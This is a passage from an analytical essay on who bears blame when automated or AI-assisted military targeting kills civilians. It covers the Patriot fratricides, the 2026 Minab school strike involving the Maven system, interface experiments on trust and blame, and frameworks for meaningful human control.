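- Patriot's way of operating was largely automatic, and the Army trained operators to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles.

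The board added that Patriot radars may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to kill somebody. This is a problem for Matthias's argument that we cannot use statistics about lifts to decide who should answer for the one that fails. Although no one could have predicted that the system would misidentify this particular Tornado, the Army could have predicted that it would misidentify some friendly aircraft, and the officers who chose the automatic procedure accepted that risk for every pilot in the area.

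John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied Patriot for the US Army, attributed the crews' behaviour to two of the Army's choices. It had automated most of the work without deciding what the crews' remaining job should be, and it had staffed the batteries with inexperienced soldiers trained mostly through drills. An operator who has only practised approving what the system proposes has little basis for refusing. Hawley therefore placed the fault in choices made years before the launches, rather than in the crews' decisions just before firing. He was not a neutral observer, because he worked for the Army and had long argued for better training.

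Neither inquiry put most of the blame on the operators or led to any known prosecution. The board wanted operators to have more control, with changes to software, displays and training. This implies a fault in the design, but the board did not accuse the manufacturer. Compared with the Vincennes case, these results suggest that operators are less likely to be blamed when the log shows they followed the machine than when it shows they departed from it. Two cases are too few to establish the pattern, and the crews also differed in rank, the time they had and the enemy they faced.

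### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. It was the deadliest American targeting error of this century by number of children killed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon's investigation.

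Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian deaths in war, has identified 157 of the dead by name. Minab's prosecutor, whom Airwars quotes, counted 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month fetus. That count replaced an earlier official total of 168, which Iranian state media still used in November.

| Source | Dead | Children among them |
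|---|---|---|
| Airwars, updated October 2026 | At least 157 | 123 |
| Minab's prosecutor, April 2026 | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Iranian state media, November 2026 | 168 | 123 |
| Los Angeles Times, September 2026 | More than 150 | At least 123 |

Some outlets reported nearly 200 dead. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) gives the state media figure as 168 children and 14 teachers, so the higher total probably comes from mistaking an earlier death toll for the number of children.

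The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), and the main American targeting database still listed the site as military. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the database. According to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, reviewers looked at the building again in later years, but nobody corrected the entry.

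Planners loaded the site and other possible targets into the Maven Smart System, which combines data from more than 150 sources. Its output listed the site as a recommended target for the first day. Maven helped staff do in minutes much of the work of preparing target lists that had taken hours in earlier wars, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

A target still had to pass through several stages of human review. In recent years, these had usually included a check by civilian harm specialists, who map the civilians around a target and look for less dangerous ways to attack it. The check was not required, and no specialist looked at the school. Central Command, the headquarters that ran the attack, had cut its team of specialists from ten people to one and decided to keep them out of planning.

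### From Iran to AI to old data

President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike on the Minab school. Weapons analysts then identified fragments from the school as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not possess, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. In March Trump said he did not know enough and was willing to live with whatever the investigators reported, according to The Daily Beast. Human Rights Watch (2026) had already concluded on 7 March that accurate guided weapons, not stray ones, had hit the school. It called for the prosecution of anyone responsible for a war crime and asked whether those people should have known the building was full of children.

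Suspicion fell early on AI. American officials had been open about using it, and on 12 March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, told a Palantir conference that Maven also identified which unit should strike a target and proposed how. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes critics who blamed overreliance on AI for targeting errors and civilian deaths. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing tools were at fault. It added that Claude, Anthropic's language model, worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not create targets directly.

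Reports published the same day, however, said a preliminary inquiry had found that American forces carried out the strike, probably because they used outdated targeting data. The Washington Post (2026), whose reporters spoke to people who knew about the use of AI in the war, also described a probable intelligence error. Within two weeks, blame had moved from the enemy to the machine and then to a database.

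Suspicion of AI persisted because old data and AI could both have contributed to the strike. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, Livingstone (2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw in the strike a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven was correct less than 30% of the time.

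These figures are poor evidence about Minab. They measure how well software recognises objects in images, but by every published account people had mislabelled the school as a naval base, and the error had been in the database for years.

### Warnings that commanders set aside

In July, CNN reported that the records of some Iranian targets carried alerts that the information was old and needed review, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* cites two sources who said that commanders did this for "expediency" and that it directly contributed to the attack on the school. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first, so fixed sites such as the one at Minab had stayed near the bottom of the list for updates.

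This resembles the commander who ignored a report that his software confused vans with launchers. In both cases somebody with authority had a general warning but not the specific fact that would have stopped the attack. The alerts showed that the entry was old, but not that there was a school. A general warning is still enough for blame, because the remedy was to look at a recent picture.

A White House official told CNN that the investigation was continuing and that the United States does not target civilians, though few of the critics had accused it of hitting them on purpose. Trump had also said in June that nobody had attacked the school on purpose. Four months after the strike, Associated Press (2026) found that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released any findings. The investigators had submitted their findings to Central Command in April, and an official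 told KEYT that the delay came from the need to examine failures that went back years and involved many layers.

### The unpublished review

The Pentagon has not published its review. Public knowledge of its contents comes mostly from officials involved in it who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg in September. They described an accumulation of smaller problems rather than a single catastrophic decision: outdated intelligence, a rushed schedule that followed from the administration's demand for an overwhelming attack, cuts in civilian protection staff, and too much reliance on Maven.

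The evidence is stronger for some of these causes than for others. The satellite images independently confirm the first, and the number of targets hit in a day makes haste easy to believe. The cuts are well documented, but their effect on this strike is uncertain. The Intercept (2026) reported that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence fell from 40 staff to nine during 2025. Bloomberg's sources could not say whether the usual check would have raised questions about the site, and former staff told ProPublica that it is impossible to know whether a stronger team would have prevented civilian deaths in Iran.

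The officials' account of Maven is narrower than much of the coverage suggested. Some staff at Central Command expected the software to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It did not, and it is unclear why they thought it would. They failed to act because the software gave no alert, which is the half of automation bias that the aircraft and drone experiments could not test. They wrongly believed the software was checking the intelligence and did not check it themselves, which is a different error from trusting a wrong recommendation.

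Bloomberg's account is hard to reconcile with CNN's, because if alerts about old data were visible, staff had no need to wait for Maven to produce one. Both accounts could be true if the alerts were in underlying databases that few people checked, or if commanders saw them while more junior staff relied on Maven. Who deserves most of the blame depends on which happened. Commanders who saw an alert and went ahead took a known risk, while staff who never saw one made a mistake that their training and software may have encouraged. Only the full review could settle which account of the alerts is right.

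A similar mistake had happened without such software. In May 1999, American bombs killed three people in the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the US government explained that its databases still had the embassy's old address. The CIA later dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. Maven may have sped up the work, and staff who spend minutes on a list have fewer chances to notice a football pitch than staff who spend hours.

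Press coverage often simplified this. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* drew on the same Bloomberg report, and the second noted that nothing in the reporting showed AI deciding by itself to attack a school. The phrase "overreliance on AI" allows both versions because it describes something people did, but readers can easily take it as blaming the machine.

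### What the maker and the agencies answered

Palantir, which makes Maven, denied that it had to answer for the data in the system or for spotting gaps in the intelligence. It also said that nothing pointed to a failure of its software. The second claim is fair on the published facts, since nobody has shown that Maven malfunctioned.

Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government keeps primary responsibility for the quality of the data. They also said that users of such tools often come to expect things the contract does not promise. Like the certification of autopilots in Elish's account, this argument leaves a job to people, in this case checking the data.

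After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. They have already caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work. In the path model, blame depends on both duty and capacity. The new functions are evidence of capacity, that the company could have built them earlier if anyone had asked or it had thought of it. They do not establish a duty, and a firm that feared an admission of fault might have hesitated to add them. However, some of Palantir's staff, including former senior officers, work inside Central Command's headquarters to keep the software running, and they were well placed to learn what its users expected.

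The Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees the databases, did not directly address their faults and referred to the thorough work of its analysts, The Decoder reports. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI helped his staff process information while humans kept the final say over what to attack. Officials usually say this to reassure people, but after Minab it also implies that humans were responsible, because the software cannot take the blame for a decision that humans made.

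### The UN finding

A few days before Bloomberg's account appeared, a fact-finding mission of the UN Human Rights Council reported reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, an indiscriminate attack that killed civilians. The mission found that the failure to verify the target went beyond negligence, and that the United States had acted recklessly, knowing there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building (Reuters, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*). It also found that the school was the intended point of impact, so the deaths were not a side effect of the attack on the base next door. It based this finding partly on survivors' descriptions of two separate strikes on the school (MyJoyOnline's *UN experts find ‘reasonable grounds’ to believe US strikes killed 177 civilians* gives other reasons; the 177 include the dead of a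 second attack in the town of Lamerd).

The mission used recklessness as its test, which avoided the obstacle Heller describes, at least under customary law. The International Criminal Court generally requires more than recklessness. A prosecutor there would need to show what a specific commander knew, but the mission's finding concerns a state. CNN's report about ignored alerts would be important evidence in such a trial if its anonymous sources testified.

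The mission also gave a reason for the strike that is missing from Bloomberg's account, saying that American forces had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. If so, somebody may have chosen the building because the commander was supposed to be there, and the old label would be only part of the explanation. Nobody has publicly reconciled the two accounts, and the mission had no access to the Pentagon's files. Some of its evidence that American forces were responsible came from press reports about the preliminary Pentagon inquiry, so its findings are not fully independent of the reporting they seem to confirm.

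Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the White House dismissed the Human Rights Council's work as "unserious nonsense" and that the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. The findings are not legally binding.

No published account names anyone whom the Pentagon has disciplined. In November, Iran's vice-president for legal affairs, Majid Ansari, said the government had submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries, with some suits filed and others still being registered. He said Iran was also considering going to the International Criminal Court. The reports are Press TV's *Iran says lawsuits filed in US, four European countries over US attack* (2026) and the Russian outlet Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), both from state media with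 an interest in the case. The American suits will face the same rule under which the relatives of the Iran Air passengers lost in court. That rule would also protect Palantir if courts apply the same reasoning to software.

### A drone that chose its own target

At Minab, people could have stopped the attack at every stage. By contrast, no operator chose the final target when a Russian drone that selects its own targets killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Of these incidents, this one is closest to the cases philosophers discuss in debates about autonomous weapons.

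The drone is still some way from the aircraft Sparrow imagined, which had reasons for bombing surrendering soldiers. Software of this kind compares what its sensors detect with patterns it has learned. Somebody decided to launch the drone towards a city where civilians live, and that person can be blamed without any theory of machine agency. A criminal case would need the launch order, the software's settings and its test results, all of which Russia holds. Secrecy is therefore a bigger practical obstacle to blaming an individual than the drone's autonomy. On Gaeta's argument, Russia is responsible for the deaths under international law, whatever its soldiers intended.

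### Four predictions and four cases

Elish's moral crumple zone fits the Vincennes best. She expects the nearest human to take the blame when the machine worked as designed and the person had some sign of trouble, and Fogarty found both. Yet the blame led to no real punishment, and the captain kept his career. In the Patriot cases the machine was plainly wrong, and investigators focused on the people who had trained and equipped the operators, not on the operators themselves. At Minab there was hardly a nearest human to blame. The accounts scarcely mention the crews who launched the Tomahawks, because they fired at coordinates others had chosen.

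Machines came under suspicion early and in headlines, as they did after Minab, but no official body has concluded that a machine was morally to blame. Investigators tend to blame people instead, for relying too much on the system or designing it badly, because an inquiry has to recommend something and reprimanding software is not useful. Participants in the scenario experiments gave machines a moderate share of the blame because they were asked about machines directly.

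Leaders drew more blame after Minab than after the earlier incidents, once reporters described ignored warnings. This fits the prediction that evidence of an ignored warning pushes blame upwards. Danaher's prediction about makers was less accurate for these incidents than in the scenario experiments. The builders of Aegis won in court, the Defense Science Board accused no company over Patriot, and Palantir has so far faced mostly questions.

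Matthias's argument that no one may be to blame applies only to harm that nobody had reason to expect, and none of the three American cases clearly qualifies. Fogarty had correct data to compare with the crew's reports, the Army knew that Patriot's identification equipment performed badly, and an analyst had noticed the changes at Minab seven years before the missile strike. People deserved blame in all three cases, but hardly anyone faced consequences. This is the problem of many hands. The people involved also have an incentive to describe the harm as the result of many small failures, because that leaves each of them with the least blame. Such an account, like the one Bloomberg's sources gave, may well be accurate.

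Four incidents are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. The cases differ in country, decade, weapon, victims and investigators. American officers or advisers wrote most of the official findings about American weapons, while the other side's accounts of Iranian deaths come largely from the Iranian government, which the same UN mission accused of crimes against humanity. Several of the outlets quoted here on Minab repeat CNN or Bloomberg, which rely on a few anonymous officials, so ten articles may amount to two or three independent accounts.

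The incidents that became public are the worst ones. If an outdated record had led to a strike on an empty warehouse, there would have been no UN report and probably no review. Nobody outside the Pentagon knows how many of the first day's 1,000 targets had records as old as the school's, or how often someone caught an outdated record before a strike.

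## Interface designs tested for their effect on trust and blame

Admiral Fogarty's proposal to display altitude on the Vincennes's large screens and the warnings that Palantir added to Maven after Minab both rest on the assumption that operators judge better when they see more information. Experiments only partly support this. Most measured trust, accuracy or workload, and very few measured blame.

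### Showing the machine's reasoning

Much of the military research on displays uses a model that Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014, called Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency. It divides what a machine can show its operator into three levels:

1. what the machine is trying to do
2. why it recommends a particular action
3. what it expects to happen if the operator follows the recommendation, to which designers often add how uncertain this is

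Operators should be able to judge each recommendation separately if they can see what the software considered. An operator who sees only "send the drone" has to rely on her general trust in the software. If she can also see that the software left fog out of its calculation, she can reject this plan and still accept the next one.

Researchers have often tested the model with people who direct several unmanned vehicles. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), software proposed a best plan and a second choice for each mission, and it was wrong in three missions out of eight. At higher transparency levels, participants performed better and trusted the software more, without taking longer or reporting more workload. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues used a base-defence task in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (2020). Participants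 also performed better when they saw the software's reasoning and uncertainty, and their trust was better calibrated, but they took longer to respond. In two experiments in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), trust rose with transparency but stopped rising when the display added uncertainty.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports different types of error separately, whereas an overall performance score can hide which errors people stopped making. In this experiment, 131 students each completed 200 missions, choosing between two unmanned vehicles in each. Software compared the vehicles on speed, fuel use and risk of detection, allowing for conditions such as rain, and recommended the better one in 75% of the missions.

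The plainer display showed how much weight the software gave to each factor. The fuller one added graphs showing how the software had scored each vehicle and which conditions it had considered. If the software overlooked a condition, that condition's symbol appeared on the map but not on the graph, so a careful student could find the mistake.

With the fuller display, students accepted correct advice more often (by 0.70 standard deviations in the group that received no confidence ratings), decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the software more. But they did not reject wrong advice more often, so their decisions improved only in the 75% of missions in which the software was right. The task weighted accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice equally, but when software recommends attacks, accepting wrong advice is the error that may kill civilians.

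The researchers suggest that people may not study the extra information closely enough to check the advice. In an earlier experiment they cite, Gegoff and colleagues (2023) told participants before each set of missions how reliable the software was. A fuller display helped people reject wrong advice when the software was less reliable, but not when it was highly reliable. People apparently look for mistakes mainly when they expect them. In another experiment, by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), people followed wrong advice more often when they had more information.

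Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies statistically and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average, but that is too few studies to rule out a benefit. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), which covers the remote control of ships, concludes that explanations improve operators' understanding more consistently than their trust. The student experiment also shows that an explanation can make people more willing to follow a machine without making them better at noticing its mistakes.

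### Pilots with four tasks at once

A fuller display can also do harm. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) tested 24 US Army aviators with an average of about 2,590 flight hours. Each pilot had to watch warning lights, answer radio calls, keep a moving circle on a target and balance fuel between tanks, all at once. When the software calculated that the pilot had too much to do, it could take over one task. In some sessions it did so by itself, and in others it made a suggestion and the pilot decided. The researchers also varied whether the display showed what the automation was doing and why.

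The fuller display increased workload and had no reliable effect on trust, though it was expected to reduce workload and increase trust. Pilots using it also understood the situation less well and were worse at predicting what would happen next. Letting the pilot decide increased trust and helped pilots understand the situation, though one of the secondary analyses points to the opposite effect on understanding.

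The trust measure combined a questionnaire with how much pilots used the automation and how long they looked at tasks the software had taken over. Questionnaire scores barely changed. The clearest difference was that pilots spent less time watching the automated fuel task when they had agreed to hand it over. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as calibrated trust, but complacent pilots would also watch the task less.

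The students and the pilots probably differed because the extra information bore directly on the students' only decision, while for the pilots it was one more thing to read during four competing tasks. The pilots also did not have to spot wrong recommendations, so the experiment could not show whether a fuller display would have helped them do so. Vogl and colleagues recommend plain displays by default, with explanations available in training or on request. This advice suits a crew under missile attack better than an analyst with ten minutes to examine one building.

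### Stated confidence and test history

A display can give the operator a number instead of a reason for the software's output. The number may be a test history, which shows how often the software has been right overall, or a confidence rating, which estimates how likely it is to be right this time.

Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment with an aid for identifying friendly and enemy forces. People who knew how reliable the aid was trusted it and relied on it more than people who did not. The West Point cadets likewise followed the "thoroughly tested" adviser more often. But in a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke, information about a system helped users judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

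About half of the students in the unmanned-vehicle experiment also saw confidence ratings. The ratings were "highly confident", which the students had learned meant 90%, or "somewhat confident", which meant 60%. When confidence was lower, students rejected more wrong advice, but they also rejected more correct advice, took longer and reported more workload. The gains and losses in accuracy roughly cancelled out, so students who saw the ratings were no more accurate overall than those who didn't. They also trusted the software no more or less.

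The percentages help explain this. Suppose the software is highly confident in 50 missions and right in 45 of them, and somewhat confident in another 50 and right in 30. A student who always accepts its advice will be right 75 times (45 + 30). If she rejects every "somewhat confident" recommendation, she will be right only 65 times (45 + 20). The lower rating alone is therefore never enough reason to reject the advice, and is useful only as a hint to check more carefully.

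Confidence ratings helped in a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots had to deal with ice on their aircraft. Low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so rejecting all of it was a good strategy. Some pilots did this, but they therefore also rejected the advice when it was right.

In targeting, a 60% confidence rating could be enough to rule out an attack because the two possible errors are not equally bad. If killing a family is nine times as bad as letting a rocket launcher escape, the operator should approve an attack only when the label is more than 90% likely to be right. The students had no reason to treat one error as worse than the other, so their results probably understate how useful a confidence rating could be in targeting. The rating would also have to stay accurate when the army uses the software in new terrain.

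### Repairing trust, or having enough of it

After a machine makes a mistake, designers can have it apologise, deny fault, explain itself or promise to do better. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) summarises a 2022 review by Esterwood and Robert of such responses. Apologies work better soon after the error than later, and explanations work less well when the error was serious. Results for denials and promises are mixed, and no method is clearly the best.

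A method that restores trust can still be harmful if the machine is not trustworthy. An apology from software that labelled a van as a rocket launcher does not help the operator judge the next van. An explanation might help, because if she learns that rain caused the mistake, she can distrust the software in rain and keep using it in dry weather.

Webb and Hunt object to concentrating on repair for a different reason. Trust also changes when nothing has gone wrong, and may fall because a robot has moved out of sight or done something its teammates don't understand. Tasks also require different amounts of trust. A slow rover mapping an empty building needs little, while an unreliable drone flying near civilians needs a great deal. Webb and Hunt therefore propose "trust satisficing", which means keeping trust good enough for the task at hand.

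If trust is too low, the team can try to raise it or give a human more control so that less trust is needed. If trust is too high for what the robot can do, a warning about the robot's limits can lower it. Webb and Hunt think that some morally difficult decisions require more trust than a robot can or should earn, and that people should make those decisions.

The proposal depends on measuring trust during a mission, when nobody has time for a questionnaire. In an experiment by Webb and colleagues, 22 people each searched a large room with two robots, and some participants temporarily lost communication with the robots. One said afterwards, "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust." Changes in trust were correlated with how closely participants moved in step with the robot they used most. Webb and Hunt suggest that robots could use such signs to detect falling trust early, but acknowledge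 that the evidence for these measures needs to be stronger.

The framework also treats more frequent overrides and closer monitoring as signs of falling trust, which could prompt a robot to try to repair it. But an operator who begins overruling a targeting system may have noticed a real fault, and reassuring her would then be dangerous. Webb and Hunt partly address this by allowing for warnings that lower trust and a review after the mission. Even so, "enough trust to cooperate" is a weaker goal than calibrated trust, because a team can cooperate smoothly with a machine that is wrong. The framework has not been tested as a whole, and none of their evidence for it concerns blame.

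### Deciding first, and what jurors thought of it

Designers can also change what the operator has to do before she accepts advice, most simply by telling her to check it. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), whenever their trust was inappropriate, people managing unmanned vehicles received a message telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. The message did not make them more accurate, but a more transparent display did. One likely reason is that the message did not show them where the mistake was.

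A stricter method requires operators to record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Participants in the aircraft and drone-strike experiments did this, but those experiments had no comparison group that saw the advice first. The best evidence on this design comes from radiology and concerns blame.

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports an experiment with 282 people acting as jurors. They read about a patient whose brain scan showed bleeding. An AI correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient received a blood-thinning drug and suffered permanent brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it. Of the jurors who read the first version, 74.7% sided with the patient,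 compared with 52.9% of those who read the second.

The radiologist had the same information and made the same mistake in both versions, so the jurors were probably giving credit for apparent care. According to Penn State, the experiment did not test why the jurors' judgments differed. It also does not show whether reading first makes radiologists more accurate, so a similar rule in an army could protect operators from blame without protecting any civilians. The medical news site AJMC (2026) points out that it is also unknown whether reading first would reduce blame if the AI missed the bleeding too.

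An earlier experiment by the same team changed what jurors knew about the AI instead. More than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed either a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest, as described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). The figures for the brain bleed were:

| What the jurors read | Sided with the patient |
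|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and jurors learned its error rate | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, the error rate jurors learned depended on whether the AI had found the bleed. When it had missed the bleed, they learned that 1% of the scans it called normal were abnormal. When it had found the bleed, they learned that half of its alarms were false. This also made them more lenient towards the radiologist, since ignoring a machine with so many false alarms is easier to defend.

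The results fit the Vincennes and Patriot inquiries, in which investigators were harder on the crew that had gone against correct data. Publishing a system's error rate might give operators less incentive to follow software they doubt.

Neither experiment changed what the AI displayed, and both concerned a radiologist's negligence in a civilian setting, with no enemy involved. Few experiments come closer to measuring how a change in interface affects blame. Arnestad and colleagues' study of manual modes does, but it is also civilian. The military displays' effect on blame cannot be inferred from their effect on trust. For example, nobody tested whether observers would blame Vogl's pilots more for an accident in a task the pilots had agreed to hand over.

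### One target shown in four ways

Extra information matters for blame, as a hypothetical case shows. Software recommends attacking a vehicle beside a farmhouse. The operator has two minutes to approve or reject the attack, and she can order a new drone picture, which takes one minute. She approves the attack without ordering a picture. The vehicle is a van, and the attack kills a family inside.

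The screen could show her four different amounts of information. Each row of the table adds something to the one above.

| The screen shows | What she could have known | What an observer could fairly blame her for |
|---|---|---|
| "Rocket launcher" | Only what she had learned about the software in training | Little, unless her training told her to check every label |
| "Picture taken 6 hours ago" | The launcher may have left | Not ordering a new picture |
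| "Confidence: 70%" | The label was wrong in about 3 such cases out of 10 | Also accepting a large risk of error |
| "Could be a civilian van: 25%" | About 25 of every 100 such attacks would be aimed at a van | Also knowingly risking civilian lives |

The first screen leaves most of the blame with other people. If the software stored the picture's date and its own confidence level but did not display them, the designers or the officials who approved the design could have prevented the deaths more easily than she could. The second screen gives her a simple remedy. The third also gives her a reason to hesitate, but a wrong label could simply mean that the target is a decoy or a wrecked truck. Only the fourth warns her that a mistake may kill civilians, and in a criminal trial that warning would be evidence of recklessness.

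The operator also has to combine the numbers. The 70% is the chance that the vehicle in the old picture was a launcher. If half of all vehicles leave within six hours, the chance that a launcher is still beside the farmhouse is only about 35%. An operator who reads "70%" and forgets the picture's date will be twice as confident as she should be. A better design would lower the confidence figure as the picture aged, or hide it until she had ordered a new one.

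All this assumes she has time to act. With 20 seconds, she could read the warnings but not get another picture, so she could only reject the target or gamble on approving it. If her commander accepts rejections, she is still to blame for gambling. If he punishes them, he is mostly to blame, because he has taken away her safe response to the warning. The fuller screen would then make her a moral crumple zone, since the maker could point to the warning and the commander to her approval.

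The table uses the path model's questions about duty and capacity to set out what observers could fairly conclude, but real observers may not follow it. The jurors in the radiology experiments were harsher on a person who overruled a correct machine, which suggests that they would be harsh on an operator who ignored a correct warning. But participants in the medical experiment with the Astra system did not blame the nurse less when the designers had done poor work, so a bare label might not protect the operator as much as it should. Researchers could test this by showing readers the same strike with each of the four screens and asking them to rate the operator, the commander and the maker separately.

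## Control arrangements and accountability rules

A better screen does little for an operator who has no time to act on what it shows. The blame she deserves for a wrongful attack therefore depends heavily on the rules about who may approve an attack, who may stop it and who is accountable for it. Debates about these rules usually focus on the phrase "meaningful human control".

### Two conditions for control

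The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase its best-known analysis in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted a theory of moral responsibility in which people control an action when it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that they have made their own. For machines, this gives two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
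- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects.

"The system" here includes the people in it. Neither condition requires a human to approve each target, and approval does not guarantee that a system meets either one.

Suppose an operator approves 60 targets a day and spends 20 seconds on each. To test for tracking, we can change a morally important fact and check whether the outcome would change too. If the vehicle on her screen carried a family instead of soldiers, the attack would still go ahead, because the software cannot tell the difference and she cannot discover it in 20 seconds. Her wish not to kill civilians would not affect the result. The system would pass the test only for errors she can see at a glance, such as a bus labeled "tank".

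The lawyer Marta Bo takes the figure of 20 seconds from the magazine +972's report on Lavender, an Israeli system that marked suspected militants in Gaza. One source said he spent about that long on each target, just to check that it was male. This check made the team responsive to the target's sex but to little else that separates a fighter from a civilian.

Tracing can fail even if a human approves every attack. The operator knows that people will hold her responsible but not how the software fails, while the programmer knows how it fails but not where the army is using it. In the example of the misidentified van, the deaths trace back to the commander because he had read the test report and chosen the district. If the report had never left the testing office, they would trace back to no one, even though the operator had approved the strike.

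Someone also sets the time limit. Sixty approvals at 20 seconds each take 20 minutes of her day. If a new drone picture takes a minute, getting one for every target would add an hour, and whoever denies her that hour or the drones has chosen speed over checking. According to an article in War on the Rocks, 1,000 strikes in 24 hours, the pace often cited for the war with Iran, leave about 86 seconds per decision. That assumes one decision at a time. Twenty teams working in parallel would have almost 29 minutes per target, so time for review depends on staffing as well as on the pace of the war.

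The two conditions are more useful for identifying clear failures of control than for confirming that control is adequate. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the system to respond to moral reasons, but officers can disagree about how much risk to civilians a military advantage justifies. It is also unclear how much a person must understand about the system. A commander who has read a one-page summary of the tests knows something about the software, but may not know how it performs in rain.

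### Four ways to divide the work

| Arrangement | What the human can do in the time available | What blame could fairly follow |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each target | In seconds, reject obvious errors. In minutes, order a new picture or ask an analyst | Skipping a check she had time for. Otherwise, blame goes to whoever set the pace |
| Supervision with a veto | Stop an attack if something looks wrong before impact | Ignoring a warning, or leaving the system in automatic mode without good reason |
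| Limits on place, time and target type | Study the area for hours or days before launch | Setting limits too wide, or not updating them when the area changes |
| Handling an opaque system | Decide from long experience whether to use it here | Using it where that experience should have warned the handler |

Approval and veto arrangements differ in what happens if the human does nothing. If the operator is distracted, a weapon that needs her approval doesn't fire and the target escapes, while a weapon she can only veto fires. A veto therefore makes sense for missile defence, where inaction may kill the crew, but is much more dangerous in a town.

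The public may not notice this difference, since participants in the medical experiment on the Astra system held the nurse about equally responsible either way. Given what Arnestad and colleagues found about manual modes, an army that adds a veto its operators can't use in time may increase the blame on them without protecting any civilians.

Limits on place, time and target type let the commander make decisions earlier, when there is time to think. For example, a weapon that attacks tanks might mistake one civilian lorry in 20 for a tank, on a road used by four civilian lorries an hour. If the commander activates it for 30 minutes, it will meet two lorries and should wrongly attack 0.1 on average. Over 24 hours, it will meet 96 and should wrongly attack 4.8. The commander cannot know which lorry it will hit, but he can estimate how many deaths he is risking, and he is to blame if that risk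 is unjustifiable. This narrows Matthias's responsibility gap to errors that would have surprised a commander who had made such an estimate.

The estimate depends on an accurate error rate, and it becomes useless if refugees start using the road. Limits set in advance also cannot protect a soldier who surrenders after launch. Bo notes that many states accept that training systems to recognise wounded or surrendering people is still difficult. Restricting such weapons to targeting vehicles and radars would remove only part of this problem, because vehicles also have people in them.

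Michael Horowitz, who worked on American autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, prefers this kind of control. He argued in War on the Rocks in 2025 that talk of "loops" falsely implies constant supervision, which even many conventional weapons lack. In his view, what matters is the judgement of the accountable person who authorises force before deployment. Sparrow's doubt about the comparison with artillery applies here too, so whoever authorises an autonomous weapon needs to know what it might select.

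### Humans as handlers

Soldiers already trust combat dogs without fully understanding them, and Wood (2026) argues that people should work in the same way with AI systems that nobody can fully explain. A dog's handler trains with it, learns what makes it misbehave and decides when to take off the muzzle. An AI system's handler would likewise take part in its training and try to trick it, to learn its limits at first hand. In the field, an officer could order the handler to carry out a task with the system, but the handler would have to judge whether using it there was lawful and halt the strike if it was not. Afterwards, the handler would help with troubleshooting and have a say in retraining.

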